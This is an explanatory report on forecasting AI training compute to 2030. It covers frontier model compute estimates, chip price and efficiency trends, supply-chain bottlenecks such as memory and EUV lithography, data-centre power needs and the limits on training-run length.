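Longer training runs have contributed to compute growth, which matters for forecasts because runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely. If they stopped lengthening, the 4.2× annual trend would fall to about 2.7× unless developers added chips faster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of growth since 2020 to longer runs, but it also states that runs have lengthened by about 1.4× a year, which would explain only about a fifth of the 4.8× annual growth it reports. The size of the slowdown is therefore uncertain too. Growth would fall to about 3.4× a year if longer runs account for a fifth of it, and to about 2.8× if they account for a third.

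### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern. Epoch thinks its final training run probably used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February. Total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

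The evidence that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 is indirect. Epoch AI's model table runs to September 2025 but has no figure for GPT-5. The table lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1e26 FLOP, while Epoch AI's list of models above 1e25 FLOP gives 6.4e25. The claim is easier to believe if the higher estimate is right, because GPT-5 could then have used several times as much compute as GPT-4 and still used less than GPT-4.5.

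Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to better returns from post-training. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From around September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods for reasoning models made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. At the old 100-to-1 ratio, tripling post-training compute raised total training compute by only about 2%, while tripling pretraining compute nearly tripled it.

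Epoch illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could achieve the same performance after only $20 million of pretraining. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies by benchmark.

These methods let OpenAI match GPT-4.5 with less compute, but it didn't apply them to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch's explanation is that they needed a lot of experimentation, which takes longer and costs more on a larger model, and training tasks that take time to design. OpenAI was also under pressure to release something, because Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch is unsure how much this mattered, because OpenAI could have distilled a large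 model into a small one.

A chip shortage made a much larger run difficult in any case. Epoch analyst Josh You estimated in an interview with Transformer that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and would have needed to commit around half of them for three months while also serving users and running experiments. Transformer's article uses Epoch's analysis as a key source, so it mostly adds detail to the explanation rather than independent support.

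Epoch predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because scaling up post-training added little compute only while it was a small part of the total. By one estimate, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining compute after eight months, and tripling it would then take about as much extra compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch expected this growth to slow within little more than a year, and new data centres to make larger runs possible again. It said the prediction could fail if, for example, high-quality pretraining data or reinforcement learning tasks were in short supply.

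Later estimates of OpenAI's hardware support the part of the argument about chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold over 2024 and 2025. A 100-day training run of 1e27 FLOP needs about 290,000 H100-equivalents at 16-bit speed and 40% utilization. Such a run would have used three quarters of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2024, but only about a sixth a year later. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it was rolling out GPT-6 Astra, but the prediction remains untested without a compute figure for the model.

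The prediction is also fairly easy to meet, because GPT-6 could use twice as much compute as GPT-4.5 and still use less than Grok 4. You's forecast did not include a pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027, whereas growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 would have reached that total by the end of 2025. The two figures are not fully comparable, because a model's total compute can include a great deal of reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Even so, You's estimate implies a slowdown in pretraining.

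GPT-5 has little effect on the trend of 5× growth per year because the trend tracks the models trained with the most compute, whether or not they are the best. According to Epoch, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Growth of 5× per year would have multiplied compute by about 56 over that period.

### The largest known run

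Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run in Epoch's data, at about 5e26 FLOP. That is 24 times the estimate for GPT-4, which means compute grew 3.9× a year between the two models. Measured from GPT-3, the rate is 4.2× a year. Both rates are somewhat below 5×, but a rate calculated from two models depends heavily on which two are chosen. Some people have suggested that xAI completed a run of 1e27 FLOP, but Transformer considers that claim dubious.

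Epoch AI's mid-2026 summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but parts of the summary are out of date. It lists the largest data centre at about 700,000 H100-equivalents, less than half the 1.5 million on Epoch's trends page for Colossus 2. The Grok 4 entry may be just as outdated. The detailed model table ends in September 2025 and contains no larger run.

If the training compute of the largest run had kept growing at 4× to 6× a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3e27 to 5e27 FLOP by October 2026. Developers may well have trained such a model, since OpenAI alone had enough chips by the end of 2025 to do so if it used them for nothing else. But Costa's audit found no training compute figure for any closed 2026 system in its sample, and Epoch's table has only three models above 1e26 FLOP, while Epoch AI projected about 30 by the start of 2027. The missing models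 could come from unusually large runs that nobody outside the companies can measure, or they could be smaller models that rely more on reinforcement learning and better methods.

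## AI chips: performance, price and production

Outsiders can measure the supply of AI chips better than they can measure the training runs that use them, because chip companies report revenue every quarter. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales from its AI revenue and chip prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips. For the H100 and the closely related H200, Epoch AI's 90% range for sales in late 2024 extends only about 17% from the central estimate. The figures for Amazon's and Huawei's chips are more speculative.

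A forecast for 2030 also needs to say how quickly chips will improve and how many of them factories can make.

### Speed, price and power

Speed per chip has grown about 1.6× a year since 2015, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. The chips in the largest training runs improved more slowly, at 1.41× a year since 2018. One likely reason is that developers keep using older designs. The last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically came out 3.9 years after the chip.

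Higher prices have offset part of the gain in AI chip performance. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, has about 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016, but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation. Performance per dollar therefore rose about 37-fold, or roughly 1.5× a year.

Epoch AI measures performance per dollar across the whole market by dividing the total performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. This measure grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. Performance here means peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in the number format, so a chip doesn't score higher just because it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.

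Performance per dollar rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips, which accounted for nearly 80% of spending by the end of 2025. The H100's estimated price fell only slightly, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The three years of data thus include just one big change of chip generation. Epoch's 90% interval for annual growth is 36–66%, which compounds to between 3.4 and 7.6 times the performance per dollar after four years. In Epoch's longer record, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, a rate that gives only a threefold gain over four years.

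The mix of buyers also affects this figure. Epoch prices Nvidia's chips at what customers pay, including Nvidia's large profit margin, but Google's and Amazon's chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e offers nearly six times the performance per dollar of an H100. If Google and Amazon bought a larger share of their chips from these partners, average performance per dollar would rise even without technical progress.

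Performance per watt determines how much computing a given power supply can support. Epoch says that leading chips become roughly 40% more efficient each year and that their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, because doubling every 2.7 years is growth of only 29% a year. Epoch's example fits the lower rate better. Nvidia's B200 from 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, an improvement of about 32% a year.

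For chip factories, the relevant measure is performance per unit of chip area. Dean (2025) uses a historical improvement rate of 1.35× a year in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about rapid AI progress. He expects Nvidia's Rubin chip, the successor to Blackwell, to be six times as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. This is the product of a 2.4× increase in silicon per chip and a 2.5× increase in performance per unit of area. A forecaster who multiplies the number of H100-sized chips a factory could make by the speed of a Rubin chip would count the extra silicon twice.

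| Measure | Growth per year | Main use in a forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× since 2015 | How many chips a training run needs |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× since 2023 | How much compute a budget buys |
| Performance per watt | 1.3–1.4× | How much compute a power supply supports |
| Performance per chip area | 1.35× | How much compute a factory can produce |

### Physical limits

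Two of the main sources of these gains are running out. The first is shrinking transistors, the switches on a chip, so that more fit in the same area. Manufacturers now work at a scale approaching that of individual atoms. The second is lower-precision arithmetic. Moving from 32-bit to 4-bit arithmetic made chips about eight times as fast, but Epoch sees little or no room to reduce precision further.

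Neither limit rules out continued progress until 2030. At 1.35× a year, performance per area grows only 3.3-fold in four years, and Dean attributes most of the next step, from Blackwell to Rubin, to a manufacturing process that already exists. Over 24 years, the same rate would multiply performance per area about 1,300-fold, which smaller transistors cannot achieve once their features are a few atoms wide. Better chip designs could still help, but long-run growth in compute would depend increasingly on making more chips. Anyone extending today's hardware trends to 2040 or 2050 therefore needs a separate argument for why those trends would continue.

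### From wafer to finished chip

Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. It prints the logic, the part that does the arithmetic, on discs of silicon called wafers, and cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the logic at high speed. TSMC then mounts the logic and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, in a step called advanced packaging.

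These steps take several months. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages it about 8 weeks before shipping. Any of these steps can limit total output, and the limiting step has changed over time.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC responded by nearly doubling its packaging capacity in 2025, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000.

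Memory then became the tightest constraint. Newer chips carry much more of it. For example, Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI calculates that memory rose from 52% of the cost of AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. By May 2026, all three memory suppliers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Epoch reported then that the shortage was expected to last through 2027.

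Advanced logic was easier to get. In 2025 the four large designers used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Most of the remaining logic went into phones, computers and networking equipment, so the designers could get more by outbidding other customers, without waiting for a new factory.

That reserve is shrinking as AI chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. In a March 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip researcher Dylan Patel argued that phone and computer makers had little capacity left to give up. He said, partly inferring from supply-chain data, that Google asked TSMC for more wafers in late 2025 and learned it could get perhaps 5–10% more for 2026. A new chip factory takes two to three years to build.

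### The lithography ceiling

Every leading chip factory also needs extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print the finest patterns on a wafer. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Patel expects the supply of these machines to become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029.

He calculates how many machines it takes to produce enough Rubin chips each year for one gigawatt (GW) of data centres. That many chips require about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre logic, 6,000 wafers of an older logic process and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer passes through an EUV machine about 20 times, for a total of 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. A machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it completes

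75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes.

Producing one gigawatt of computing capacity a year therefore takes about 3.5 EUV machines. These cost around $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the capacity itself. Nearly half of the EUV passes are for memory and older logic, so expanding memory production to relieve the current shortage also uses EUV capacity.

Patel estimated that chipmakers already had 250–300 EUV machines, and that ASML would add about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and just over 100 a year by 2030. That would bring the total to about 700 by 2030, enough to make chips for 200 GW of data centres a year if every machine were used for AI chips.

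Patel says ASML cannot simply double its output because its suppliers are highly specialized. The light source, for example, hits tiny droplets of tin three times with a laser, and Carl Zeiss makes the lenses. Patel also thinks companies throughout the chip industry have been slow to expand because they have lived through booms and busts and do not expect demand for 200 GW a year. This part of the limit on production comes from business expectations, which can change faster than physical constraints.

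ASML's expansion plans seem to have changed somewhat since March. In October 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly another 30% in 2028. If that applies to EUV machines, annual output would rise from 70 to about 118 in 2028, well above Patel's path. Even so, if output then stayed at 118, there would be about 790 machines by the end of 2030, and the ceiling would rise only to about 226 GW. The effect of faster production by 2030 is limited because machines already in use or due in 2026 make up a large part of the total.

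ASML still expects demand for its machines to exceed its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). ASML sold 17 EUV machines in the third quarter, a rate of 68 a year, close to the 70 that Patel assumed. His ceiling is probably somewhat too low, because for simplicity he left out upgrades that make existing machines more productive, and these are selling well.

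### The AI 2027 production model

Dean's forecast, published in April 2025, combines two growth rates:

1.35 (performance per chip area) × 1.65 (chip area produced) ≈ 2.25× a year

The second rate comes from packaging and memory, which he expected to limit output through 2027. He assumed that raw capacity for both would double each year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to package and need taller stacks of memory. The doubling was a good guess for packaging in 2025, but the factor of 1.2 is a judgement and harder to check.

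| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip area produced (millions of H100-sized chips) | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Performance per area (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| New capacity (millions of H100-equivalents) | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Total stock at year end (millions of H100-equivalents) | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |

New capacity is the product of the first two rows. In 2027, for example, 25 million H100-sized chips with 2.4 times the H100's performance per area provide 60 million H100-equivalents. The headline forecast starts from a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025. If the stock grows 2.25× a year, it reaches 93 million by the end of 2027, which Dean rounds to 100 million.

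Most of the model is independent of the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI takes over much of AI research. One small exception is performance per area in 2027. The historical trend would give 2.2, but Dean raised the figure to 2.4, mainly because he expected a wave of chips specialized for inference, some designed with the help of AI. Without this adjustment, new capacity in 2027 would be 55 million H100-equivalents.

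Dean thought logic wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028. He estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's relevant production lines in 2023. He projected that AI chip area would triple by 2025, which would raise the share to at most 9% even if TSMC built no new production lines. Epoch's estimate for 2025 is 12%, although it covers a slightly different set of factories, so AI may reach the wafer limit somewhat earlier than Dean expected. He expected the limit to slow growth in chip output after 2027 from 1.65× to about 1.25× a year. Performance per area would still improve, so the computing capacity of new chips would grow about 1.7× a year.

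### New sales and total stock

AI chip sales have so far grown faster than in Dean's model. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023 and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. The 2023 rate reflects the surge in demand after ChatGPT's release. Sales of the H100 and H200 alone rose from about 57,000 chips in the first quarter of 2023 to 422,000 in the fourth.

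The 2.5× annual growth rate is consistent with the price data. Dividing it by the 1.49× annual gain in performance per dollar gives growth in chip spending of about 1.7× a year, similar to the 70% annual growth in the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure.

Growth in sales is different from growth in the stock, which is all the capacity in existence. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, while new capacity was 2.7 times that of 2024. Both can be true because the stock grows by whatever companies add to it:

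growth in stock = 1 + (new capacity this year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

The stock tripled to 20 million over the year, so it started at about 6.7 million and companies added about 13.3 million, twice the amount that already existed. The next table extends these figures, assuming that sales keep growing 2.5× a year and no chips are retired.

| Year | New capacity (millions of H100-equivalents) | Stock at year end | Growth in stock |
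| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3.0× |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7× |
| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6× |

If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, the growth rate of the stock will gradually approach 2.5× as well. It is still higher because the surge of 2023 started from a small base. An older Epoch estimate that total capacity had grown 3.3× a year since 2022 is therefore consistent with the current growth rate of sales. The stock also responds slowly to changes in sales. If sales stopped growing after 2025, companies would still add 13 million H100-equivalents in 2026, increasing the stock by two thirds.

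Some of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were not yet running. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Dean's forecast of 18 million was close to both the number sold and the number in operation assuming a one-quarter delay. However, if sales grow 2.5× a year, the stock at the end of 2027 would be more than a third larger than the 100 million he forecast. These comparisons are approximate because Dean's H100-equivalents account for number format, while Epoch's are based on 8-bit speed.

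Sales growth may already be slowing, but the evidence Epoch AI has found is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. Google's chips had no such lull. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. The number of chips grew by about 65%, and faster chips accounted for the remaining factor of 1.2.

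### How far lithography would slow growth

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, projects that growth in the world's AI computing will slow from about 2.2× a year in 2026 to 1.25× by 2031, mainly because of limits on EUV lithography. Total capacity would rise from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031.

This projection measures compute by the power it uses, so its growth rates are lower than they would be in H100-equivalents. If chips continue to do 30–40% more computation per watt each year, 1.25× growth in gigawatts means roughly 1.6–1.75× growth in computing capacity. That is close to the 1.7× that Dean's model implies after 2027. But the agreement adds little confidence in either figure, because Europe 2031 draws heavily on Dean's forecast and takes its number of EUV machines from Patel.

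The projected slowdown also depends on how many of those EUV machines make AI chips. Growth of 1.25× to 370 GW means adding about 75 GW in 2031, less than 40% of the 200 GW a year that Patel's 700 machines could support. Europe 2031 accounts for this gap by assuming that only about half of EUV capacity goes to AI and that memory and packaging also limit output. If AI companies outbid phone and computer makers for most of that capacity, growth could stay well above 1.25×.

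Even so, annual sales probably could not keep growing 2.5× a year until 2030, when they would reach about 1.3 billion H100-equivalents. Dean projects that data centres will need 550 watts per H100-equivalent in 2027. If efficiency then improved by 30–40% a year, the chips sold in 2030 would need roughly 260–330 GW, which exceeds Patel's ceiling even if AI used every EUV machine in the world. If sales growth slowed to 1.7× a year from 2028, the chips sold in 2030 would need about 80–100 GW. The world's stock at the end of 2030 would then be about 900 million H100-equivalents, compared with 2.2 billion if sales kept growing 2.5× a year.

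## Power, data-centre sites and the length of training runs

A training run needs many chips working at the same time, usually in the same place, so its developer has to find a site with enough electricity. The power a run draws depends on its length as well as its total FLOP. A developer that trains for twice as long needs half as many chips, and therefore half the power, to reach the same total.

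### From chips to megawatts

The H100 has a power rating of 700 W. A common server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip, because it also contains ordinary processors, cooling and network equipment. In large clusters the total is around 1,500 W per chip, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a paper that Epoch AI prepared for the Electric Power Research Institute, a US non-profit. xAI's first Colossus site fits this figure, with 150 MW for 100,000 H100s. In its 2024 study of whether compute could keep growing until 2030, Epoch AI used a slightly higher value of 1,700 W. At that rate, the cluster that trained Llama 3.1 405B needed

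16,000 chips × 1,700 W = 27.2 MW

This is peak capacity for the whole facility. Many data-centre statistics include only IT power, which covers the servers and network equipment. Cooling and other building loads add 10–30% to that at large AI sites.

### How much power a 2030 run would need

The 2024 study scales Llama's 27 MW up to a run of 2e29 FLOP, about 5,000 times Llama's training compute. Power would grow much less than 5,000-fold. Chips had been doing 1.28 times as much computation per watt each year, which comes to about 4× by 2030. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would double computation per watt again. Runs were also getting 20% longer each year, so by 2030 they would last three times as long, or 216 days instead of 72. A longer run doesn't save energy, but it spreads the energy over more days. Together, these changes give

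27.2 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.7 GW

Epoch rounds this to 6 GW, which is only about 0.5% of US generating capacity but a lot for one customer. Aluminium smelters, among the most energy-intensive industrial plants, need up to about 1 GW.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Power for the run |
| --- | --- |
| Epoch's calculation | 5.7 GW |
| Chip efficiency grows 1.4× a year (7.5× in total instead of 4×) | 3.0 GW |
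| 8-bit arithmetic saves no power | 11 GW |
| Runs last nine months | 4.5 GW |
| Runs last 100 days | 12 GW |
| Runs stay at 72 days | 17 GW |
| Compute grows 5× a year, to 6e29 FLOP | 17 GW |

Several of these assumptions could be wrong at once. If 8-bit arithmetic saved nothing and runs lasted 100 days, a run of 2e29 FLOP would need about 24 GW. With faster gains in efficiency and nine-month runs, it would need 2.4 GW, a tenfold difference in power for the same number of FLOP.

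The twofold saving from 8-bit arithmetic is uncertain. DeepSeek and Nvidia have trained models partly in 8-bit formats, but EPRI warns that lower precision can make training less effective or reduce utilization. Developers may also use the extra speed to train larger models, in which case power demand would not fall.

### The forecast by Epoch and EPRI

The EPRI paper, published in August 2025, works with growth rates:

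growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

With past values, this gives 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26) ≈ 2.3× a year, close to the 2.2× that Epoch measured for the largest runs since 2018. GPT-4's cluster drew 22 MW and Grok 3's drew about 150 MW, which is about seven times as much power for roughly 20 times the training compute.

The paper assumes that until 2030 compute grows 4.2× a year (3.6–4.9×), efficiency 1.33–1.52× and run length 1.1–1.2×. The upper efficiency rate includes a switch to 8-bit training. A simulation that samples the three rates at random from these ranges gives power growth of 2.6× a year, with 80% of results between 2.2× and 2.9×. The largest run would then draw 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

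That range leaves out some uncertainty about the starting point. The paper describes a baseline of around 100 MW in early 2025, but five years of growth from there would give 5–21 GW. The published range matches a start of about 80 MW, which is the value of the fitted trend line in the paper's appendix. Starting from Grok 3's 150 MW would give 8–31 GW.

Power demand grows faster in the forecast than in the past trend, mainly because run length is projected to increase more slowly, so developers would need more chips at once. They might instead accept slower growth in compute, as Epoch AI notes in its summary of the paper, so the paper also extends the historical 2.2× trend, which gives the lower end of its range. A separate dataset gives a similar result. It shows that the power needs of AI supercomputers have doubled every year, and Epoch AI calculates that the largest would need 9 GW in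 2030 if this continued.

All of these figures describe demand. The EPRI paper does not model how much power utilities could supply, and it says that 10 GW training runs may not be feasible by 2030.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI tracks the record for computing capacity in a single data centre. The table shows selected record holders from its June 2026 analysis. Entries from July 2026 onwards were projections at the time.

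| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (xAI, now SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus (Meta) | 760,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
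| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

The record has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. This rate comes from only ten observations, and when Epoch varied the data to allow for errors in capacities and dates, most results fell between 2.3× and 5.1×. Epoch expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then a return to the trend. Even then, Hyperion would be somewhat below the fitted line, which reaches about 5 million H100-equivalents in January 2028.

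Power capacity has grown more slowly than computing capacity because chips have become more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power grows 2.3× a year, doubling every ten months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks New Carlisle first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW, followed by Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

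These power figures also help to check the size of Colossus 2, which Epoch's trends page lists at 1.5 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.1 million. Epoch AI (2026) predicts that the site will eventually have 1.82 million H100-equivalents and 1,531 MW of IT power, or 840 W per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 946 MW is enough for 1.1 million, so the 1.5 million figure probably includes capacity that was not yet running.

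The 840 W is about a third less than the 1,275 W per chip of an H100 server. Colossus 2's chips are about three years newer, so efficiency improved by only about 15% a year. If that rate continued, the 2030 run in Epoch's 2024 calculation would need nearly 10 GW instead of 5.7 GW. However, efficiency improved faster in broader samples of chips, by 26–40% a year according to the EPRI paper.

Gigawatt sites can take two years or less to build, according to Epoch AI (2025). Colossus 2 had no computing capacity in February 2025 and was projected to become the world's largest site by July 2026, 17 months later. Meta's Hyperion is taking longer. Epoch's records for it begin in December 2024 and show no capacity before 2027. Meta plans at least 2 GW there, and possibly 5 GW, supplied by three new gas plants.

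Epoch AI mostly infers these dates and capacities from satellite images, permits and company statements. For example, it generally assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless cooling or power equipment is still missing. Its estimates of cooling capacity could be wrong by a factor of two, although the errors were smaller in the cases Epoch could check.

### Whether power will limit training

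In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that power would probably limit training runs before chip production did. It projected that US data-centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW. If the best-supplied company had a third of that and devoted 80% of its share to one run, the run would have about 8 GW. This is more than the 5.7 GW the run would need, but Epoch's range for the supply was 2 to 45 GW.

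The strongest reason to expect a shortage is that the grid takes so long to expand. A developer can build a data centre in two years, but new US power plants had recently waited five years on average for a grid connection, and a transmission line takes about ten years. Existing power plants offer limited relief because long-term contracts already cover much of their output. When Amazon arranged to take up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities objected and tried to limit the supply to 300 MW.

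Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power. Colossus 1 relied on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI estimated in June 2026 that turbines at Colossus 2 could support about 900 MW of IT power.

On-site gas has its own shortages, though. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports that gas turbine orders rose 70% in 2025 and that only about a fifth of on-site gas projects for US data centres have started land clearing or construction. To keep a data centre running reliably, developers have to install 30–70% more generating capacity than it needs. Sites also need batteries because the load from AI servers can change by more than half of its maximum within a second. The IEA expects on-site gas to power around 15–27 GW of data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, but doubts that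 it is necessarily faster than a grid connection at scale.

The IEA also expects less growth overall. It projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple between 2025 and 2030, while the EPRI paper considers it plausible that the world's AI power capacity will grow tenfold, from 10 GW to over 100 GW. If capacity only tripled to 30 GW, a single 6 GW run would use a fifth of it.

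The main reason to think that developers will find the power anyway is that a company that can afford the chips can probably afford the electricity. A gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt to build, or $2,500 with carbon capture, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost over $17,000. Epoch calculated that paying for both the plants and their fuel would add about 20% to a developer's hardware costs. It expected this to rise to 40% by 2030 because it assumed that chips would get cheaper faster than they got more efficient. The EPRI paper assumes that the two rates are roughly equal, which would keep the added cost near 20%.

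The United States has also expanded its power supply quickly before, adding a net 250 GW of gas plants between 2000 and 2010. EPRI has raised its forecast of data centres' share of US electricity use by 2030 from at most 9.1% in its 2024 study to 9–17% in its 2026 update, according to Energy Central's *Powering Intelligence*.

The evidence suggests that developers can overcome the power shortage for a run of a few gigawatts if they commit early enough. Epoch estimated that expanding supply rapidly with gas or solar would take three to five years from the decision, so the supply for 2030 depends largely on decisions made by 2027. Supplying more than 10 GW in one place looks much harder. Epoch expected all the data centres in Northern Virginia, the largest US hub, to have only about 10 GW in total by 2030.

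### Training across several sites

Developers can get around a power shortage at one site by splitting a training run between several. Within a run, groups of chips already process separate shares of each batch of text and calculate how the model's parameters should change. They then combine their results and update the model once per batch. The groups can be in different data centres as long as the network between them is fast enough.

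Distance between data centres causes only a small delay. Epoch AI considered a fibre loop of 11,000 km linking data centres across the United States. A signal takes about 55 milliseconds to travel round the loop, and each update requires two trips, so the delay is about 110 milliseconds per update. A 300-day run could still make about 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens in each batch, it could process about 900 times as many tokens as Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1.

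The volume of data is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, each update involves sending

2 × 16 trillion parameters × 8 bits ≈ 256 trillion bits

A single high-end network switch handles 51.2 trillion bits a second, so this transfer would take 5 seconds. Developers can use many switches in parallel, and switches are getting faster. Epoch expected connections between data centres to be about 80 to 400 times as fast as one such switch by 2030, which would cut the time to less than a tenth of a second. The extra fibre would cost little compared with the chips.

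Google has trained Gemini models across data centres in several metropolitan areas, and it has reportedly linked clusters 15 to 50 miles apart. But in June 2026 Epoch AI described multi-campus clusters as uncommon and said developers had demonstrated them only at smaller scales than the largest sites. Anthropic predicted in 2025 that the largest runs would need networked clusters drawing 5 GW by 2027, but it did not present a plan to build one.

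How much it helps to split a run across sites depends on where they are. Two campuses 15 miles apart can have separate grid connections, which avoids a limit at either site, but they may still depend on the same utility and power plants. Avoiding a regional shortage requires sites in different parts of the grid, and longer distances make coordination harder. Splitting a run doesn't reduce the total chips or power it needs. Companies are still planning single sites of several gigawatts, which suggests they prefer to avoid the complexity of split runs while suitable locations remain.

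Reinforcement learning may be easier to spread out than pretraining, because generating text does not require one large, tightly connected cluster.

Multi-site training also makes the size of the largest data centre a less reliable guide to the largest possible run. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI counts buildings less than 10 km apart as one data centre, so Google's linked clusters would count as separate sites.

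### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

The 1.4× annual growth in training time comes from Epoch AI's analysis of 38 large language models released since 2020. Grok 3 trained for perhaps 120 days, somewhat longer than GPT-4. Falcon-180B trained for 180 days, the longest disclosed run among recent large models.

Starting a run early has a cost, because the developer commits to the chips and methods available at the time. Suppose a company wants to finish a model by a certain date. It can start now and train for longer, or wait and use better chips and methods for a shorter time. Epoch assumes that better methods make each FLOP three times as useful every year, and that chip performance per dollar improves 1.35× a year. Waiting a year therefore makes each month of training about 4.05 times as productive. For a run that lasts L years and ends on a fixed date,

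value of the run ∝ L × 4.05^(−L)

This is highest when L = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, the same as Epoch's median estimate. The 90% interval for that estimate is wide, at 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because estimates of progress in methods range from 2× to 6× a year. An earlier version of the analysis gave a limit of 14–15 months. If runs keep lengthening at 1.4× a year, they will reach the newer 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

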